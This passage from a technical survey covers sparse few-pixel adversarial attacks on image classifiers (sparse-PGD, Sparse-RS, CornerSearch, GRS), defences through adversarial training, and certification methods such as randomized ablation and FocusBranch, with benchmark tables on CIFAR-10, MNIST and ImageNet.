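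Small changes to the scores often leave the same pixels selected, so the search stalls. If the mask hasn't changed for three steps and the model still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new random scores. The exact gradient is also zero for all pixels outside the mask, so their colours would stay at their starting values. Zhong and Liu therefore built a second version that updates every pixel's colour with an unprojected gradient, which isn't set to zero outside the mask. The exact, or projected, version is better at refining a good mask, while the unprojected one explores more, and neither is best on every model.

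Zhong and Liu tried adaptive step sizes, momentum and the DLR loss, which had made PGD reliable under other norms. None of them strengthened sparse-PGD, so it uses fixed step sizes and cross-entropy. It still did far better than earlier gradient attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network trained for L2 robustness, accuracy with a budget of 20 pixels was 55.0% under SparseFool, 17.2% under PGD0 and 5.8% under unprojected sparse-PGD. SparseFool did worst partly because it isn't designed to stay within a fixed pixel budget.

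Sparse-PGD can also change whole rows or patches. The mask then selects groups of pixels instead of single ones, and the rest of the attack stays the same.

### Searching without gradients

If the gradient poorly predicts the effect of large changes, an attacker can test them directly. The one-pixel attack does this with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate changes and keeps the better ones. It needs only the model's outputs. To compare it with SparseFool, Modas and colleagues first allowed it one pixel, then raised the number until the model misclassified the image. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, the one-pixel attack found sparser perturbations than SparseFool on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it needed 5.5 times as many pixels as SparseFool and took more than a thousand times as long.

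CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, is more systematic. It tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel, one pixel at a time, and ranks the results by how far they move the model towards an error. If no single change is enough, it combines changes from the top 100, drawing the higher-ranked ones more often, and gradually allows more pixels. On the Network in Network architecture, it needed fewer pixels than the gradient attacks:

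| Attack | Uses gradients | MNIST, success | MNIST, median pixels | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Yes | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Yes | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | Yes | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| CornerSearch | No | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

Gradient-based attacks had usually been stronger under L2 and L-infinity. The drawback of CornerSearch is that it needs many queries. Before combining any pixels, it tries eight colours at each one, which takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for an ImageNet image.

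*Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced a random search based on the same idea as Square Attack. It starts by setting $k$ random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step, it swaps some of them for other random pixels and keeps the new set only if the loss improves. The number of pixels swapped falls from most of the set to one as the search goes on. On ImageNet, it succeeded more often than CornerSearch and used far fewer queries.

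*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simplified calculation to show why random swaps work despite the huge number of possible sets. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels in an image are helpful, the attacker may change 20, and 10 helpful ones are enough to cause an error. If the attacker picks a new random set each time, each try has at most about a one in 70 million chance of success. If the attacker instead swaps one pixel at a time and keeps each improvement, the first helpful pixel takes about 20 tries, the tenth takes about 45, and all ten take about 300 tries. This calculation assumes that pixels contribute independently. Real networks came close to this in the paper's tests, where the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing another predicted the effect of the swap with a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00.

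### Sparse-AutoAttack and its weak spots

Zhong and Liu combined the two versions of sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS to make sparse-AutoAttack, modelled on AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 steps, and the later ones run only on images where the earlier ones failed. Sparse-AutoAttack became the standard test of robustness to attacks that can change only a limited number of pixels.

The following results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* show why it needs all three. They are robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last column is for Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the paper's own attack:

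| Model | Pixels | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for L-infinity | 20 | 9.4% | 15.7% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L2 | 20 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD | 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
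| ImageNet transformer, trained for L-infinity | 100 | 15.9% | 15.8% | 34.0% | 14.7% | 14.5% |

Sparse-RS picks pixels at random, so it fails where the gradient would have been a good guide. With about 50,000 pixels to choose from, 10,000 steps may not be enough. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient even when the loss gets worse, so it fails where the gradient is misleading. On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, the gradient's ranking of new pixels was partly reversed, and the network kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy under Sparse-PGD than under random search.

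Zhong and Liu attribute this gradient masking to the shape of the permitted set, since projecting onto a non-convex set can send the search in a direction quite unlike the gradient's. The GRS paper attributes it to the rule for accepting steps. It argues that a misleading gradient only slows down an attack that rejects bad moves, but can ruin one that accepts every move. An experiment favours this second explanation. When GRS accepted every proposed set, with its proposals otherwise the same, robust accuracy rose by 9.1 to 29.2 points. The shape of the permitted set may still partly explain why sparse-PGD's proposals are bad.

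### How GRS uses the gradient

GRS is a random search like Sparse-RS, except that the gradient influences which swaps it tries. It starts with $k$ random pixels in random colours, and each step goes as follows:

1. Use the gradient to predict how much each unchanged pixel would lower the margin at its best extreme colour. This is its add score.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each changed pixel is contributing now. This is its drop score.
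3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring high add scores, and the same number to drop, favouring low drop scores.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's signs suggest.
5. Run the model on the new image. Keep the new set if the true loss has improved, and otherwise return to the old one.
6. After a rejected swap, don't propose any of those pixels again until the attack has accepted another swap or has too few pixels left to choose from.

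The first steps swap 80% of the changed pixels, and this share halves at fixed points until the attack swaps one at a time.

A temperature $T$ controls how strongly the scores influence the draw. GRS rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws a pixel to add with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is its rescaled add score. For adding pixels, $T$ is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is only 1.6 times as likely to be added as an average one. For dropping pixels, $T$ is 1, and a pixel two standard deviations below the average is 7.4 times as likely to be dropped as an average one.

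The difference reflects how well the gradient predicts the effect of dropping or adding a pixel. On the four robust ImageNet models, the drop scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with the true effects, and the add scores at most 0.12. A few pixels on these models also have huge add scores, and their true effects differ most from the predictions. Lowering the temperature for adding pixels to 1 made the attack keep proposing these same few pixels, so robust accuracy rose from 7.4% to 13.0% on one of the models and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another.

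Most of the attack's strength comes from checking the true loss. In five CIFAR-10 tests of an earlier version of GRS, replacing the colours suggested by the gradient's signs with random ones raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points, while choosing pixels at random raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The signs, which FGSM already used in 2014, therefore helped the attack more than the gradient's ranking of pixels did.

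### Results on 18 settings

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GRS in 13 CIFAR-10 settings with budgets of 5 to 20 pixels, and on five ImageNet models with a budget of 50 pixels. In 17 of the 18 settings, GRS matched or beat the best single member of sparse-AutoAttack, and either came within one point of the whole ensemble or beat it. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings, statistically level with it in nine, and weaker in one, the L2-trained network in the table. Across all CIFAR-10 settings, GRS found 455 errors that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble found 263 that GRS missed.

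GRS also needs less computation than the full ensemble. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, each step of GRS or sparse-PGD takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and each step of Sparse-RS takes one. A step of the full ensemble therefore takes up to seven. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the ensemble's three members run in full. When the earlier version of GRS was given almost the same amount of computation as the ensemble, it was significantly stronger in 8 of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings and weaker in one.

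The comparison has some limits. Three of the attack's settings, including the temperature for dropping pixels, were chosen after nine variants were tried on two of the five ImageNet models. The final test used other images, and the gains were similar on two of the three remaining models but smaller and not significant on the ordinary ResNet-50. With a budget of 100 pixels, the ensemble was slightly stronger on that network, leaving 0.3% accuracy compared with 0.9% for GRS. GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS for an attacker who sees only the outputs.

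GRS lowered accuracy by 3.4 points more than Sparse-RS did on the network in the table that was trained against sparse-PGD, and this remains unexplained. GRS should have had no advantage there, because the gradient's rankings pointed the wrong way and its suggested colours were no better than chance.

GRS and the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble each still succeed on some images where the other fails. On the ImageNet transformer with 50 pixels, accuracy was 28.4% under sparse-AutoAttack and 26.4% under GRS, but only 23.4% of images were classified correctly under both.

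## Whether robustness under one norm carries over to sparse changes

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2016 paper by advising developers of defences to establish robustness under L2. They wrote that a defence which stops their L2 attack will also stop their L0 and L-infinity attacks. This makes sense for these three attacks, because the L0 attack runs the L2 attack in every round and the L-infinity attack minimises the same difference between logits. A defence that leaves the optimiser without a usable gradient would therefore disable all three.

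Most defences that work against the L2 attack only increase the distance to the nearest error, without stopping the attack altogether. A larger distance under one norm doesn't necessarily mean more changed pixels. For example, in the paper's results for random targets on CIFAR-10, defensive distillation raised the mean L2 and L-infinity distances by about 80%, but raised the mean number of changed pixels only from 13 to 15.

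### How far the budgets overlap

A CIFAR-10 pixel that goes from black to white changes by 1 in each of its three channels. If $k$ pixels do this, the L1 norm of the perturbation is $3k$ and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{3k}$:

| Pixels changed from black to white | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| 20 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |
| Usual budget | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

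One such pixel already exceeds the L2 and L-infinity budgets. A mid-grey pixel can change by only 0.5 in each channel, but that change still has an L2 norm of 0.87, which is over the limit. The L1 budget, however, allows any change to four pixels.

The same arithmetic turns a guarantee under a norm into a guarantee for pixels. If the nearest error is at an L1 distance of $r_1$ and an L2 distance of $r_2$, an attacker has to change at least

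$$k \ge \frac{r_1}{3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k \ge \frac{r_2^2}{3}$$

pixels. To rule out errors from 20 changed pixels in this way, a developer would need a guarantee for an L1 budget of 60 or an L2 budget of 7.75. The L2 budget would also let an attacker change every coordinate by about 36/255, more than four times the usual L-infinity budget. Under L-infinity, the budget would have to be 1, and the attacker could then replace the picture with any other.

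A guarantee against changes to a few pixels doesn't cover small changes to every pixel either. Moving every coordinate by 1/255 uses an eighth of the L-infinity limit of 8/255 but changes all 1,024 pixels, so a network could be provably robust to any 20-pixel change and still misclassify an image changed this way.

This only establishes what a guarantee under one norm implies about a guarantee under another. A network might still withstand changes it wasn't trained to resist, for example if training made it rely on patterns in the image that are harder to disrupt.

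### Guarantees for every norm from L1 upwards

Two guarantees are enough to cover all the norms between them, as Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, showed. Suppose a network makes no error within an L1 budget of $\varepsilon_1$ or an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon_\infty$. Any perturbation that does cause an error must then change some coordinate by more than $\varepsilon_\infty$, and its total change must exceed $\varepsilon_1$. Its L2 norm is smallest when the other coordinates share the rest of the change equally, so the norm is at least

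$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} .$$

This is a weak guarantee for images because $d$ is large. With the paper's CIFAR-10 budgets of 2 for L1 and 2/255 for L-infinity, it gives an L2 distance of only 0.037.

A linear classifier has a better L2 guarantee. Its decision boundary is flat, so if the L1 and L-infinity balls both lie on the correct side, the smallest convex set that contains them does too. This set contains an L2 ball of radius about $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty}$, which is 0.125 here and doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

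Many networks are built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and computes a linear function within each. Croce and Hein used a training penalty that pushes both the boundaries of these regions and the decision boundaries away from each training image under L1 and L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, they could prove that 35.4% of the test images were safe under L1, L2 and L-infinity. Accuracy on unaltered images was 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network.

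The proof covers every norm from L1 upwards but not L0, because a limit on the number of changed pixels doesn't limit the size of each change. Changing a single colour pixel can produce an L1 distance of up to 3, so an L1 guarantee of 2 doesn't cover every one-pixel change. On MNIST the L1 budget was 1, the most that a greyscale pixel can change, so for the 79.2% of digits with a proof, no change to any one pixel can cause an error. On a set of German traffic signs the L1 budget was 3, the most that a colour pixel can change, and 47.6% of the images had a proof.

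Croce and Hein also ran L1 and L-infinity attacks on ordinary networks for all four of their datasets. None of the adversarial examples from either attack fitted the other norm's budget, so the attacks were finding errors where the two sets of allowed changes don't overlap.

### L1-based examples on an L-infinity-trained network

An early experiment tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial digits on three undefended networks at once and then showed them to the trained one. They tuned each attack for the highest success rate and tried to make the network output a randomly chosen digit:

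| Attack | Success rate | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 188 | 8.9 | 0.60 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 92.9% | 117 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| EAD | 98.5% | 93 | 7.7 | 1.00 |

EAD, the elastic-net attack with an L1 penalty, succeeded far more often than PGD while making about half the total change. But all three attacks exceeded the L-infinity limit of 0.3, so the results don't contradict the robustness that Mądry and colleagues reported. Sharma and Chen objected to the limit itself, which they considered unrealistic for an attacker. They argued that EAD's digits looked less distorted than PGD's at a similar L-infinity norm, but they judged this from example images without testing it on other people.

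EAD's changes had an L2 norm of 7.7, about the same as turning 59 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white. But the training budget allowed a change of 0.3 to every pixel, which has an L1 norm of 235 and an L2 norm of 8.4. By both measures, the network failed on smaller changes than the largest ones it had been trained to withstand.

Training with a bigger L-infinity budget, one possible way to cover large changes, failed just above the original limit when Sharma and Chen tried it. With a budget of 0.3, the retrained network correctly classified 98.2% of unaltered digits and 91.1% of those altered by PGD. With a budget of 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, the score of a network that answers "1" for every image.

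Croce and Hein reached a similar conclusion in 2019, citing several papers, including one by Schott and colleagues (2018), as evidence that L-infinity training leaves a network no more robust than an ordinary one to small changes under other norms. Schott and colleagues also built MNIST models to withstand L0, L2 and L-infinity attacks. The random search in *Sparse-RS* later found more cases where changing a few pixels fooled these models than earlier attacks had, so the models were less robust than researchers had believed.

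### L1 accuracy after training under other norms

The claim that L-infinity training gives no protection under other norms is probably too strong, but the protection is limited. Croce and Hein measured it in 2021 by running L1-AutoAttack on their own L1-trained CIFAR-10 network and on models that used other groups' training methods. The table leaves out one model whose misleading gradients make its results hard to compare:

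| Trained against | Models | Accuracy at an L1 budget of 8 | Accuracy at an L1 budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 3 | 58.2–60.6% | 46.5–51.9% |
| L2 | 3 | 42.9–50.7% | 24.0–31.0% |
| L-infinity | 4 | 16.0–30.1% | 4.9–15.1% |

The ranges for the four kinds of training don't overlap at either budget. The same developers trained two of the models, one for L2 and the other for L-infinity. On unaltered images the L2 model was only slightly more accurate, at 91.5% against 88.7%, but at an L1 budget of 12 it scored 26.9% and the L-infinity model scored 4.9%.

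L2 training may carry over to sparse changes better than L-infinity training because it includes some fairly concentrated changes. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker move one coordinate by half its range, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits each coordinate to about 3% of its range. L1 attacks tend to change individual coordinates by much more than 3%, though they don't always need to.

### Accuracy when a few pixels change

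Zhong and Liu tested many of the same kinds of model on few-pixel changes. They gave sparse-AutoAttack a budget of 20 pixels, about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. The last column of the table adds results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which ran both sparse-AutoAttack and its own attack, GRS, on many of the same models. It counts an image as robust only if it withstood both, using 1,000 or 2,000 test images per model:

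| Trained against | Models | Unaltered images | Sparse-AutoAttack | Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% | not tested at 20 pixels |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% | 2.6–4.2% |
| L2, 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% | 3.9–11.1% |
| L1, 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% | not tested |
| Sparse changes, using PGD0 | 2 | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% | not tested |
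| Sparse changes, using sparse-PGD | 2 | 84.5–89.8% | 36.2–61.7% | 31.9–56.3% |

Models trained under L-infinity or L2 lose nearly all their accuracy when attacked with sparse changes. They still do better than an ordinary network, which kept 5.0% accuracy when the two attacks could change only 5 pixels and 0.1% when they could change 10. An attacker needs roughly four times as many pixels to do the same damage to an L-infinity-trained network.

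L1 training helps more, as the geometry suggests, but not enough. Changing twenty pixels can produce a total change of 60, five times the budget used to train these networks. *Sparse-RS* provides further evidence that the size of the total change matters. Its search changed either 24 pixels or 24 single coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, and the advantage of an L1-trained network over an L2-trained one was clearer when the limit applied to coordinates. A change to 24 coordinates has an L1 norm of at most 24, while a change to 24 pixels can reach 72.

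On ImageNet, L-infinity training gave less consistent protection. Allowed to change 20 pixels, sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 15.0%. Two L-infinity-trained ResNet-50s kept 16.9% and 14.8%, a smaller L-infinity-trained network kept 9.5%, and an L-infinity-trained transformer kept 42.9%. With 100 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, the transformer kept 11.7% and the other four networks kept less than 3%.

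Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unaltered photographs, so the two ResNet-50s may have lost a smaller share of their correct answers than the ordinary network did. Even so, L-infinity training didn't make them much more accurate under a 20-pixel attack. The transformer's result may be due as much to its design as to its training, and these tests can't separate the two because they didn't include an ordinarily trained transformer.

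### Training against sparse attacks

Training on sparse changes directly is the obvious remedy, but it requires a strong, fast attack. Croce and Hein's PGD0, which projects every step onto the pixel budget, is fast enough but too weak. Networks trained with it kept 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy when Zhong and Liu attacked them with PGD0, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack, less than any network in the table trained for L-infinity. As with FGSM training in 2017, the networks had learned to resist only the attack used in training.

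Zhong and Liu replaced PGD0 with 20 steps of sparse-PGD and changed the attack in three ways to suit training:

- For each batch of images, it picks either the projected or the unprojected gradient at random. This gives the network both kinds of perturbation without the computation of running two attacks.
- It waits for ten steps without progress before drawing a new set of pixels, instead of three. With only 20 steps, frequent restarts would leave too little time to improve any one set.
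- It may change more pixels during training than in the test. The networks tested with 20 pixels had trained with 120.

They used two kinds of training. The first trains on adversarial images alone, as Mądry and colleagues did. The second, called TRADES, trains on the unaltered image and adds a penalty if the network's outputs for the original and altered images differ. The TRADES version did much better, with 89.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.7% under sparse-AutoAttack. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 4.1 points below the ordinary network's, while the L1-trained networks were 13 to 18 points below.

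The 61.7% is probably still too high, because GRS later found errors that the ensemble missed. On the 2,000 images tested with both, accuracy was 61.3% under sparse-AutoAttack alone and 56.3% under the two attacks combined.

This training is slow because every update needs 20 gradient steps per image. Under other norms, developers sometimes save time by training with a single step. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that this is unstable for sparse changes. The network overfits to the weak attack, and the loss is much rougher than under L1, L2 or L-infinity. The likely reason is that a small change to the weights can change which pixels the attack picks, so the next update trains on a quite different image. The paper's remedy is to smooth the loss.

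### Training for several norms at once

If each kind of training protects mainly against its own kind of change, a developer could combine them. Tramèr and Boneh attack every training image separately under each norm. They then update the weights using either the average of the losses or the largest one:

$$\frac{1}{3} \sum_{p} \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon_p} L(x+\delta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{p} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon_p} L(x+\delta) ,$$

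where $p$ is 1, 2 or infinity. With three norms, this roughly triples the computation for the attacks. Maini and colleagues (2020) use a single attack that tries a step under each norm and keeps the most damaging one before continuing.

Training against all three norms lowers accuracy on both unaltered images and L1 attacks. In Croce and Hein's L1 tests, the three models trained this way classified 82.0% to 84.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.1% for the L1-trained network. Under L1 attacks with a budget of 12, they were 8 to 14 percentage points less accurate than that network. Some loss is expected, because resisting all three kinds of attack is harder than resisting L1 attacks alone.

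Croce and Hein compared single-norm and combined training on four datasets in 2019. In the following table, an image counts as robust only if attacks under L1, L2 and L-infinity all failed:

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.5% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 11.4% | 76.7% |
| L2 | 74.1% | 1.2% | 41.0% | 37.9% | 74.2% |
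| L-infinity | 95.3% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 72.9% |
| All three norms | 95.1% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 42.9% | 64.6% |
| Penalty for provable robustness | 87.6% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 36.2% | 53.0% |

On three of the four datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing, training for L-infinity alone did at least as well as training for all three norms. Combined training had a clear advantage only on the traffic signs. Robustness under one norm can therefore carry over to others when the budgets are small. On CIFAR-10, the budgets were 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity, between a sixth and a quarter of the usual ones. Some of the accuracies may be too high because the L1 attacks of 2019 were weaker than later ones.

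None of the three norms limits the number of changed pixels, so it isn't clear that combined training would help against sparse attacks. The L1 part of the training should help most, but networks trained for L1 alone kept only about 17% accuracy when 20 pixels changed. Models trained for all three norms are less robust under L1 than those networks and would probably do no better against sparse attacks. The formulas would allow a fourth attack that limits the number of changed pixels, but adding it would require more computation and probably reduce accuracy further.

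### Proofs by random ablation

Randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, gives a lower bound on robustness to sparse changes. It makes many copies of an image, keeps a random set of pixels in each and blanks out the rest. A network classifies each copy, and the method returns the most common class.

An altered pixel affects only the copies that keep it. If an image has $N$ pixels, each copy keeps $s$ of them and the attacker changes $k$, the share of possible copies that contain at least one altered pixel is

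$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s} .$$

The attacker can shift at most a share $\Delta$ of the votes, so a class that starts with more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$ of them keeps its majority, no matter which pixels the attacker changes or by how much.

Suppose each copy of a CIFAR-10 image keeps 50 of its 1,024 pixels. An attacker who changes 5 pixels can affect 22% of the copies, so any class with more than 72% of the votes is safe. An attacker who changes 20 pixels can affect 64% of the copies, and could overturn even a unanimous vote. Keeping only 20 pixels per copy lowers that 64% to 33%, but a class then needs more than 83% of the votes to be safe, and the network has to recognise each image from 2% of its pixels.

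In practice the system counts votes on a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also applies only to the vote, so the network could still fail if someone used it without the vote. Deng and colleagues say that ablation methods give strong guarantees but make every classification considerably slower.

### Proofs for the network itself

FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' verifier, proves robustness for an ordinary network without changing how it classifies images. It can't check trillions of pixel sets one by one, so it handles them in large groups. Each group contains all changes that include at least a certain number of pixels from a chosen part of the image. For each group, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, no change in the group can cause an error. Otherwise, the verifier splits the group into smaller ones,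 which have tighter bounds. If the bound still isn't positive when a group contains only one set of pixels, an exact solver either proves that set safe or finds an adversarial example.

The main test used 11 small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 100 images each and a time limit of 30 minutes per image. Deng and colleagues first searched for adversarial examples with σ-zero and tried to prove only the images that were still classified correctly. Together, the attack and the proofs give upper and lower bounds on the average robust accuracy of these networks:

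| Pixels changed | Proved robust | No known error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 76% | 77% |
| 5 | 58% | 67% |
| 6 | 33% | 59% |

With 3 changed pixels, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are equal for all 11 networks, so the exact value is known. With 6, a quarter of the images are undecided. With 5, FocusBranch proved 641 of the 740 remaining images robust, while the strongest earlier verifier proved 375.

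Training can make a network's robustness easier to prove without making the network much harder to attack. Deng and colleagues further trained one fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, using a method designed for provable robustness to few-pixel changes. When up to 6 pixels could be changed, 59 images had no known change that caused an error on the original network, compared with 60 on the retrained one. The verifier proved robustness for 13 of the 59 and 29 of the 60.

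The 11 networks have between 384 and 4,504 neurons. Deng and colleagues tested two other networks on ten images each, only for changes to 3 pixels. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, the verifier proved robustness for eight of the nine remaining images, in an average of 13 minutes. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, it proved robustness for four of the five remaining images, in an average of 5 minutes.

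The models in the 20-pixel attack tests are much larger. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has roughly half a million neurons. Raising the budget from 3 pixels to 20 also increases the number of possible pixel sets from about 180 million to $5 \times 10^{41}$.
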